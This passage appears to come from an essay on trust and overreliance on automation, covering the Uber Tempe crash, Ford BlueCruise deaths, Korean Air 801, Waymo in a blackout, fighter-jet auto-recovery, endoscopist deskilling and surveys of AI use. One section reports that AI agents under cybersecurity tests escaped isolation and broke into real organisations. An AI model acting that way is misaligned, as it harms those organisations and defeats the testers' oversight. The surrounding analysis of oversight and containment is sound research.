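On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car and take over if necessary.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, which Uber's software handled badly. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was walking into the car's path. The operator was supposed to brake in an emergency. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults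 Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that it had also prevented its own system from braking immediately in an emergency.

The operator had been supervising Uber's car for about 19 minutes, and the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency".

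Investigators knew a good deal about where the operator looked but much less about what she believed. She may have thought the car could handle anything on that road, or she may have been bored and given it no thought. Marc Green points out that the car had completed the test route 72 times. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so much routine and that the NTSB should not have named the operator as the main cause.

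Seventy-two uneventful trips are weak evidence that a car is safe. A car that had a fatal failure once in every 100 trips would still complete 72 without one almost half the time. But someone who had sat through such trips would understandably stop expecting trouble, and Uber, which had recently stopped putting a second employee in each car, could have foreseen this. Green's argument is weaker as a defence of using a phone, because losing attention over a long watch is different from deliberately turning it to something else.

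Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Whatever her share of the fault, the outcome resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where the nearest human takes the blame for a system that other people designed.

### Two hands-free Fords

Ordinary drivers have no employer supervising them, so Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes in 2024, drivers could ignore the road without the system stopping them.

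On the night of 24 February, a Ford on an interstate in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. A car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. Eight days later, at 3:16 am in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars just after the vehicle in front had swerved around them, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Investigators found no record that either Ford or its driver had braked or steered before impact.

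On 31 March 2026, the NTSB ruled that both Ford drivers were distracted because they relied too much on BlueCruise. In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was probably using the navigation system, and the Honda may have stopped there because of alcohol. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver was also drunk, and cannabis may have worsened her impairment.

The camera system had three weaknesses:

- Its five-second limit on looking away was long. At 75 mph, a car travels almost 170 metres in that time.
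- Brief looks at the road kept restarting the clock. If one second was enough, a driver could look away for four seconds out of every five and never receive an alert.
- It could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Nor had Ford designed it to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off and at speeds well above the limit. The Philadelphia car was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, which gave it roughly 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. The investigators thought that at 45 mph its safety systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. They recommended that Ford's cameras detect repeated short glances away from the road, and that BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on.

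Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford said it "remains committed to safety" and would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford also noted that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That finding does not answer the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly of things BlueCruise did as designed, and a system with no broken parts can still be unfit for the way people use it.

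### A warning system switched off

Distrust has also contributed to deaths. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway on Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. Air traffic controllers there had a computer that could warn them if an aircraft was flying too close to the ground. It had produced so many unnecessary warnings that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, had turned them off within 54 nautical miles. The warnings still worked only in a one-mile-wide ring over the sea, at the edge of the system's coverage.

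The NTSB's *Controlled Flight into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) attributed the crash mainly to the flight crew's errors, especially the captain's handling of the approach and his colleagues' failure to challenge it. But it listed the inhibited warning system as a contributing factor. If the system had been fully on, it would have alerted the controller roughly a minute before impact, leaving enough time to warn the crew.

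The false alarms were a problem, but the regulator responded too broadly. An altitude warning may be unreliable along one approach path and reliable a few miles away, so engineers could have adjusted it where it gave trouble. The regulator did not limit its distrust to the unreliable warnings, so the controller lost the reliable ones too. He had not chosen to give them up, unlike a worker who stops answering an alarm.

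### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and in the street, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service.

In a blog post a few days later, Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The cars had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that staff fell behind, and the cars waited.

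An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If five requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait at all. If a power cut raises that to 40 a minute, 300 requests will be queued after 15 minutes, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes.

Each request for help was a sensible precaution on its own. It was also an example of what Nielsen called systems trusting humans, since the design gave a remote worker's judgment more weight than the car's. But the arrangement depended on cars needing help at different times, and they all relied on traffic lights powered by the same grid. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation checks early in its deployment and would now adapt them to its larger fleet. It also planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could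 proceed more decisively. That would shorten the queue of requests but remove a human check during an emergency.

### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real organisations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated but broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's tests had been misconfigured.

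People who test whether a model can break into computers can't assume that it won't try. These developers were therefore mostly trusting the test's isolation. People can configure isolation incorrectly, so it needs its own evidence that it works. The developers may also have trusted the models, perhaps without deciding to, to stop if a target turned out to be real.

A long run of tests without an escape does little to justify either kind of trust, because the barriers may have held or no agent may have tried to pass them. To find out whether the barriers hold, somebody has to attack them deliberately before the test begins.

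### Automation in light aircraft

Reviews of many accidents can reveal patterns that a single investigation can't. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports on one such review, a briefing that the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee published on 16 November 2026. The briefing covers controlled flight into terrain in general aviation, which is mostly private and other small-scale flying. In these accidents, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, as happened on Guam. General aviation has about 40 such accidents a year, and about half are fatal.

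The committee found that automation had contributed to some of these accidents, by day and by night, in good visibility and in cloud. It warned of overreliance on autopilots and of declining skill at flying by hand. An autopilot can hold an aircraft's height or heading while ice builds up on the wings, fuel drains unevenly or a sensor fails, so the pilot doesn't notice the problem. Bainbridge described the same masking in industrial plants. Some autopilots for light aircraft can't relate the aircraft's position to the terrain, so they will hold a steady course towards a hillside.

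The committee advised pilots to learn their autopilot's limits, practise flying by hand and know how to disconnect it quickly. But it also credited better cockpit technology with helping to reduce these accidents, and said that automation "is by no means a bad thing". Walsh doesn't report how many of the accidents involved automation. Several of the other causes, such as flying by sight into cloud, can be fatal with or without an autopilot. In a study of 41 accidents, 11 pilots had flown by sight into cloud, and all 11 accidents were fatal, although six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments.

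### Whether complacency is a cause

Investigators often say that operators were complacent or relied too much on a machine. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to such explanations in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Researchers had defined complacency as overconfidence, boredom, contentment or a lack of suspicion. Dekker and Hollnagel argued that these definitions replace one label with another and do not specify the psychological process behind complacency.

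They also thought such explanations were hard to prove wrong. Suppose an investigator says that the Royal Majesty's officers missed the letters "DR" because they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the letters, the explanation is circular. It would fit any missed signal, including one too small to notice from the officers' console. Green makes a similar complaint about the Tempe investigation, calling complacency a concept from folk psychology.

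In *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* (2008), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that these concepts are supported by many experiments, make predictions that can be proved wrong and point to different remedies. An overloaded operator needs less to do, while one who trusts a machine too much needs better information about it. Researchers can also measure complacency separately from its results, by recording which instruments people look at and how often. In Parasuraman's gauge-monitoring experiments, people missed many failures only when the automation's reliability was constant and they had other tasks, a difference that a label fitting every outcome would not have predicted.

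The reply works for experiments but only partly for accidents. An experimenter can record how someone monitors a machine before it fails and compare this with how often they should check it. Few accident investigators have both a recording and a standard to judge it by. The investigators of the Tempe crash came closest. A camera inside the car had filmed the operator, who spent much of the trip on her phone, and no reasonable standard would allow that from someone supervising an experimental car. The investigators of the Royal Majesty grounding had to rely mainly on what the officers said afterwards.

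One test that respects both sides is whether the investigator could have called the monitoring inadequate before knowing about the accident. The second officer's monitoring would count as inadequate under that test, because he ignored the missing buoy and misled his captain about it. The Patriot crews, by contrast, followed their training, and calling them complacent would draw attention away from the people who designed that training.

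The NTSB has generally treated complacency as only part of the explanation for these accidents, and its recommendations have gone beyond telling people to pay attention. After the Royal Majesty grounding, it recommended alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them and autopilots that compare independent sources of position. After the Ford crashes, it asked for better cameras and limits on speed.

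### What case reports can't establish

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who were told the outcome judged it to have been more likely than those who weren't. After the F-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, saying that he had enough evidence to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The officer had only moments to pick out the evidence that the board later knew was important, and he believed that a ballistic missile was on its way.

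Investigators also rarely examine uneventful trips for comparison. The Royal Majesty's second officer said he never used Loran-C to check the GPS. That was poor practice, but he had presumably done the same on earlier watches that ended safely. His habit helps explain how the error went unnoticed, but can't by itself explain why this voyage failed and the others didn't. Nobody knows how many other ships' officers were equally careless, or how many noticed a silent GPS failure in time and never had to report it.

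For the same reason, researchers can't tell from accident reports whether automation makes people safer overall. Suppose pilots make 100,000 flights with an autopilot and have 10 accidents, and make 20,000 flights without one and have 8. An investigator would see more accidents with the autopilot on, and might find overreliance in several of them. Yet the accident rate would be one in 10,000 flights with the autopilot and one in 2,500 without it. Even those rates would be misleading if pilots used the autopilot mostly on easier flights. A fair comparison requires exposure figures, such as the mileage that researchers use to calculate crash rates for driverless fleets.

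For cars like the two Fords, even the count of accidents is unreliable. The NTSB found that US rules did not require such cars to record whether automation was on or what alerts it gave. Ford's system for sending data from its cars did not directly report that an airbag had gone off, and the company could be slow to learn of a crash. Manufacturers also differed in how many crashes they reported and where they got their information. The regulator's data are therefore probably incomplete, and companies that collect more information about their crashes may look worse.

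## Operators observed and surveyed at work

Accident investigators rarely examine uneventful trips, but researchers can record them with cameras in ordinary people's cars, or study everyday use of a program through its logs. They can follow people for weeks instead of minutes, doing things that matter to them. Unlike experimenters, they do not control when people switch a machine on, and those who like it use it most, so a difference between driving with and without automation may come from the driver or the road. Recordings show what people did, but usually not how much they should have relied on the machine at that moment. Surveys can reach far more people, but they record only what people say they do and believe.

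### Drivers filmed for a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that car insurers fund, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to film volunteers in borrowed cars. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied 29 people from the Boston area who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and keep her hands on the wheel. Analysts went through the video of highway driving and noted when drivers were eating, grooming, handling a phone or using the car's controls and screen. The researchers split the drivers into three groups because Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study. These are the shares of driving time that each group spent on such distractions:

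| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted with it later. Lee and See's loop would predict this, since a driver who sees the car steer well for two weeks has less reason to watch it.

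But the percentages for these groups are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist on highways for a total of about 36 minutes. The 24.7 percent of that time spent distracted is about nine minutes, and one driver could account for much of it. Group A used the system for about an hour, and its small difference from manual driving in those weeks was not statistically significant.

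IIHS's own summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), says that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That is true of the last two weeks, but not of the whole month. Weighted by hours, group A was distracted for about 11 percent of its time with Pilot Assist that month and 14 percent without it, and group B for about 11 percent with it and 12 percent without.

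According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as they were at the start. In Reagan and colleagues' later analysis of these drivers (group A), however, the figure of 17 compares driving with Pilot Assist to manual driving in the same weeks. The odds rose nearly tenfold from the drivers' first two weeks using the system. Their hands-off time with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5 percent to 6.2 percent, or about four minutes.

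Group C provides much more data, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist, and its drivers were distracted for about a third of that time from the beginning. The researchers had recruited these drivers for their highway mileage. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later version of the study, suggests that so much time on roads where the system works well may have made them comfortable sooner. Instructors had also trained the groups differently, emphasising the system's limitations to groups A and B but its benefits to group C. That could explain the early distraction just as well, and if so, a 90-minute introduction can influence how people drive for a month. The study can't separate these causes from each other or from the software updates.

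All three groups also used Pilot Assist less as the month went on. Group C had it on for 44 percent of its highway driving time in the first two weeks and 24 percent in the last two. Groups A and B switched it on less often but also paid less attention when it was on, so a single measure of reliance would miss one of these changes.

Drivers may also switch the system on because they want to do something else. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, MIT researchers studied 16 Tesla owners and found that they looked down or at the central screen more, and drove hands-free more, immediately after engaging Autopilot, Tesla's similar system. That is too soon for boredom to be the cause. If a driver engages Autopilot to answer a message, the automation makes the distraction easier but does not cause it, and she might have answered the message on the same quiet stretch of road even without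 Autopilot.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 times that drivers chose to switch Autopilot off. With Autopilot on, they looked away from the road for longer at a time but made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving.

### Learning the timing of the reminders

Carmakers try to limit distraction with reminders, and drivers learn how these work. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed an icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, then slowed the car and became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

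The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that stopped at the first stage rose 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel, and they nudged it before the sounds began.

Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week one to week four. They also looked away from the road and did other things more. After a reminder stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner than they had at first.

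These drivers had become well calibrated to the reminders, but the reminders' timing is unrelated to when Autopilot will fail, so a driver can learn it perfectly and still be surprised by a stationary truck. A nudge of the wheel can restart the sequence without restoring the driver's attention, much as brief glances at the road did with BlueCruise's camera.

Mueller and colleagues analysed only the ten seconds of footage before and after each reminder, so they did not measure whether drivers were less attentive over whole trips. Many reminders were unnecessary by the system's own standard. In about half of the first-stage cases that analysts could judge, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

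The researchers think the lockouts deterred serious misuse, because the number of lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But there were only 16 in total, and one driver accounted for 12 of them. That driver may have learned to avoid the penalty, or may just have had fewer long drives later in the month. The evidence is clearer that reminders can change behaviour, but whether they can make drivers pay attention depends on what drivers have to do to stop them.

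### What drivers say about their cars

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports on a survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation. Among people who used Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53 percent were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. The figure was 42 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, though none of the three systems could drive without supervision.

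Design and advertising are plausible reasons for the gap. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to music, whereas Nissan's system required hands on the wheel and has "assist" in its name. But the owners also differed. Most Cadillac and Tesla owners in the survey were men, while about half of Nissan's were women, and people who want a car that drives itself may be more likely to buy one advertised that way. The survey's phrase "comfortable treating" is also vaguer than behavior recorded on video, since a driver might say yes and still look at the road most of the time.

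Most owners who had received attention reminders called them helpful. The Volvo and Tesla recordings suggest caution, since a driver can find a reminder helpful and still learn to get round it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, based on a survey of 1,260 owners, instead considers letting the driver steer within the lane without turning the system off, as BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist do. The idea is attractive because steering, unlike nudging the wheel to silence an alert, is part of the driver's job, but a survey can't establish that it makes people watch the road.

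### Fighter pilots and a system that takes over

Drivers can be too willing to leave automation on, but the engineers who developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) worried that pilots would turn it off. The system monitors a fighter aircraft's path and the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a tight turn and cannot respond to a warning.

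The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in F-16s in 2014. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, report that it had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. They list its design priorities in order as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts its main job last. The system waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it doesn't disturb deliberate low flying.

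A warning system can't wait that long, because the pilot needs time to react. An aircraft at 450 knots travels about 460 metres in two seconds. A warning early enough to allow for those two seconds will also sound on many low passes that the pilot has under control. Auto GCAS can intervene later, and therefore less often, because it acts for the pilot.

Avoiding needless interventions is especially important when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a pilot is about to hit the ground on one flight in 20,000, and the system wrongly takes over on one flight in 500. Pilots would experience 40 needless takeovers for every necessary one. If that led them to switch the system off on half their flights, a system that could prevent 99 percent of crashes would prevent only about 50 percent. A system that acted later and could prevent only 90 percent would save more people if nobody switched it off.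 The regulator that disabled most of the altitude warnings at Guam had faced the same problem, and its solution removed the protection those warnings gave.

Pilots' accounts support this reasoning. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which avoiding nuisance activations was a prominent factor in how pilots came to trust the system. One pilot thought a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off. This is one person's prediction rather than observed behavior, but it shows how little room for error the designers believed they had.

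Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots for *A longitudinal field study of Auto-GCAS acceptance and trust* (2017). The pilots generally trusted the system while keeping what the researchers call a healthy scepticism, and news of lives saved increased their trust. Trust gained this way is close to warranted, because the saves result from the system's ability to do its job. The researchers also found that pilots might fly differently, perhaps closer to the limit, because the display shows how near the aircraft is to an automatic pull-up.

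The record of saves is unusually good field evidence because investigators can reconstruct each one. But the count has no denominator, and judging the balance the designers chose would also require the number of needless activations and of flights with the system off, along with any crashes it failed to prevent.

### Controllers and pilots whose skills fade

Many air traffic controllers report the problems with automation that Bainbridge predicted for industrial operators. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in South Africa, North America, Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for a doctorate in aviation law. In an article that allAfrica carried in 2026, she reports complacency, overreliance, fading manual skills and a heavier workload when automation fails. Most of the controllers said their systems didn't work together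 and that they used unofficial workarounds, some of which led to aircraft flying closer together than they should.

The controllers also said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none of them knew how their organisations were already using it. A controller can't calibrate her trust in AI she doesn't know is there, and a researcher couldn't infer from her stated distrust how much she relies on it.

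Hendrikse began with a rise in South African aviation incidents while new technology was being introduced. General aviation accidents rose by 69 percent in 2021–2022 from the year before. Automation is a weak explanation for that increase, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's flying the year before, and most light aircraft accidents have little to do with controllers' equipment. The article gives no sample size or percentages for the survey, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

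In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues measured how pilots' skills had faded by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse at these mental tasks. If these results hold in real cockpits, occasional hand-flying may preserve manual skills, which need practice less than the mental skills do.

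### Endoscopists working without AI

Doctors may lose a skill faster than that. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had got used to these marks performed without them.

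Researchers compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. The main comparison included only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the difference is real and the patients were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

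After AI arrived, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it, so doctors can't have kept it for the hard cases. But nobody randomly assigned centres to get AI. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so doctors may have hurried or been tired. The patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed.

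The results with AI add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than the same centres had found without AI a few months before, although randomised trials have usually found that such software raises detection. The doctors may have lost skill and the software made up only part of the loss, or workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection with or without AI. The study's data can't show which explanation is right, and a comparison group of centres that never adopted AI would have helped a good deal.

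Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have developed a bad habit rather than lost skill, so "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. They may have grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen and search less carefully when there is none, much as radiologists in experiments followed false suggestions. Three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to search. Retesting the same doctors after a break from AI could distinguish the two explanations, because a bad habit might disappear after a week without the software, whereas lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

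### What users let a coding agent do

Coding agents can log nearly everything their users approve, refuse or interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, many of them with the company's agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user had turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

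Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from a user's request until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they do it by monitoring its work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

Interruptions would probably rise even if nobody became more vigilant, because a user who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. Suppose people interrupt 15 percent of turns in automatic sessions and 2.5 percent in the others. If the automatic share of turns doubles from 20 to 40 percent, interruptions rise from 5 to 7.5 percent of all turns, although nobody behaves differently in either kind of session. A shift to watching is still plausible, and it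 resembles what a good manager does with a competent employee. But many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, about 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Fewer approvals might instead reflect calibrated trust. A user who has seen the agent edit files correctly several hundred times has evidence that it edits files reliably. If her trust is well calibrated, she will automate those edits and keep approving the actions that could do lasting damage. Averages over whole sessions can't show whether people do this. In data from businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. The drop is not encouraging, though complexity isn't the same as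 risk, and approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds of them.

Operators may approve a machine's requests out of fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of requests. That rate is compatible with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because if 97 percent of requests should be approved, a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share. To tell whether users are paying attention, a researcher needs to know which requests they should have rejected. One way is to plant requests that are plainly wrong but harmless, with users' consent, and count how many are approved.

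Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that the experienced group consists of unusually heavy users. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study ended early in 2026, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. These users may have used automatic approval from their first week, so some of the apparent effect of experience could come from cautious people using the product less or giving it up. Anthropic also points out that because manual approval was the default, some users may only have been discovering a setting they had wanted all along, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

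Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells the agent, which can do more paid work if it runs for longer without stopping. The company argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has since made automatic operation the default on several plans, with software screening the agent's actions in place of the user. It says this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It may be right, since a human reviewer who approves everything stops no harmful actions. But outsiders can't inspect the private logs, and Anthropic's own model did the labelling in much of the study. To its credit, the company also published findings that weaken its case. The model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human oversight are probably lower than reported.

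Limited evidence from elsewhere shows a similar pattern with experience. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist, studied users of the coding tool Cursor in 2025 and found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. They may give better instructions or be better at recognising good code, and either would justify accepting more of it. The data come from another company that sells agents, though Sarkar doesn't work for it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Melissa Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and found that 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. This suggests that most organisations still gave agents little autonomy, while the heaviest users of Claude Code gave them much more.

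Researchers cannot tell from these logs how much oversight the work needed. To judge whether a user was right to let an agent run for 40 minutes, they would have to know how much a mistake would have harmed her and how often the agent makes mistakes on such tasks, which requires separate reliability tests.

### Trust and use in surveys

Large surveys often find that more people use AI than trust it. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About 66 percent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it.

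People can use machines they don't trust, as the nurse does with the hospital's infusion pump. A question about "AI" in general also covers everything from spam filters to weapons, so we can learn very little from the answer about trust in any particular system. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and then checks the answer is using the machine without trusting it much.

The survey's questions about checking are more useful. Among employees who used AI at work, 66 percent said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56 percent said they had made mistakes because of it. People are more likely to hide such behaviour than to invent it, so the true figures may be higher. But skipping a check is sometimes reasonable, and the survey did not record what was at stake each time.

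Software developers show a wider gap between trust and use. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, which drew about 49,000 responses, 84 percent were using AI tools or planned to. Only 33 percent trusted the accuracy of the output, and 46 percent distrusted it. A year earlier, 43 percent had trusted it and 31 percent had distrusted it. Trust fell even though the tools improved a good deal that year. Developers may have lost faith after seeing mistakes, like the forecasters in Dietvorst's experiments. They may instead have expected too much in 2024 and corrected themselves, or begun to give the tools harder work. The respondents were visitors to a programming website who chose to fill in a long questionnaire, and they were not the same people each year.

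Developers who distrust AI-written code don't always check it. The software company Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code* report, published in January 2026. Of these, 96 percent said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from this result, and developers who did not fully trust the code may still have trusted it a good deal. Even so, if the answers are honest, at least 48 percent of those surveyed had some doubts about the code and sometimes submitted it unchecked.

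People can also misjudge whether relying on a machine helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools for each task. Afterwards, the developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer when they could use them. The trial was small and the tools were those of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much time today's agents save. But these developers misjudged even the direction of the effect, though they had done the tasks themselves and seen the results within hours.

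## The evidence that makes trust in a system justified

Experience with a machine can leave a person with the wrong opinion of it. The developers in METR's trial, for example, used AI tools for hours and still misjudged whether the tools helped them. Experience can also leave a person with the right opinion for a bad reason, and then that opinion may not change when the machine does.

### Trust that depends on the machine

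In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust warranted when the machine's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they imagine someone making the machine better or worse at its job. The operator's trust is warranted if it would change too, and unwarranted if it would stay the same, even if it happens to be at the right level.

Suppose Dana and Eric use a translation app that gets 95 percent of sentences right, and both think it gets about 95 percent right, so their trust is perfectly calibrated. Dana bases her estimate on 200 translations that a bilingual colleague marked, while Eric bases his on the app's elegant design. Then the company switches to a cheaper model that gets only 80 percent right. If Dana repeats her check, she will find about 40 mistakes instead of 10 and trust the app less. Eric will trust it as much as before because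 it looks the same.

Jacovi and colleagues use a similar example, which also shows why people like Eric are often right. A company with a large budget tends to produce both a good interface and a good model, so the two often occur together although neither causes the other. Eric will be wrong about any company that spends its money on the interface alone. Dana could eventually be wrong too, because 200 sentences marked last year don't show how well this year's model performs.

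Most people's trust has several causes, so asking how far it would fall is more useful than asking whether it would fall. The answer also depends on what a person trusts the machine to do. Jacovi and colleagues call this the "contract", and they think people should always state it. Dana's 200 sentences might justify using the app for restaurant menus but not for a lease.

One account describes two ways a machine can earn warranted trust. It can show how it reaches its decisions, though this helps only people who know what good reasoning on that task looks like. It can also perform well in tests or real use, which justifies trust only if those cases resemble the ones the user will face.

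### Whether familiarity is enough

Nielsen called familiarity the easiest way to build trust. Familiarity can justify trust when failures are common and easy to notice. A commuter who has made 500 hands-free trips without trouble has good evidence that trouble occurs on fewer than about one trip in 170. If her car began to drift out of its lane every week, she would trust it less.

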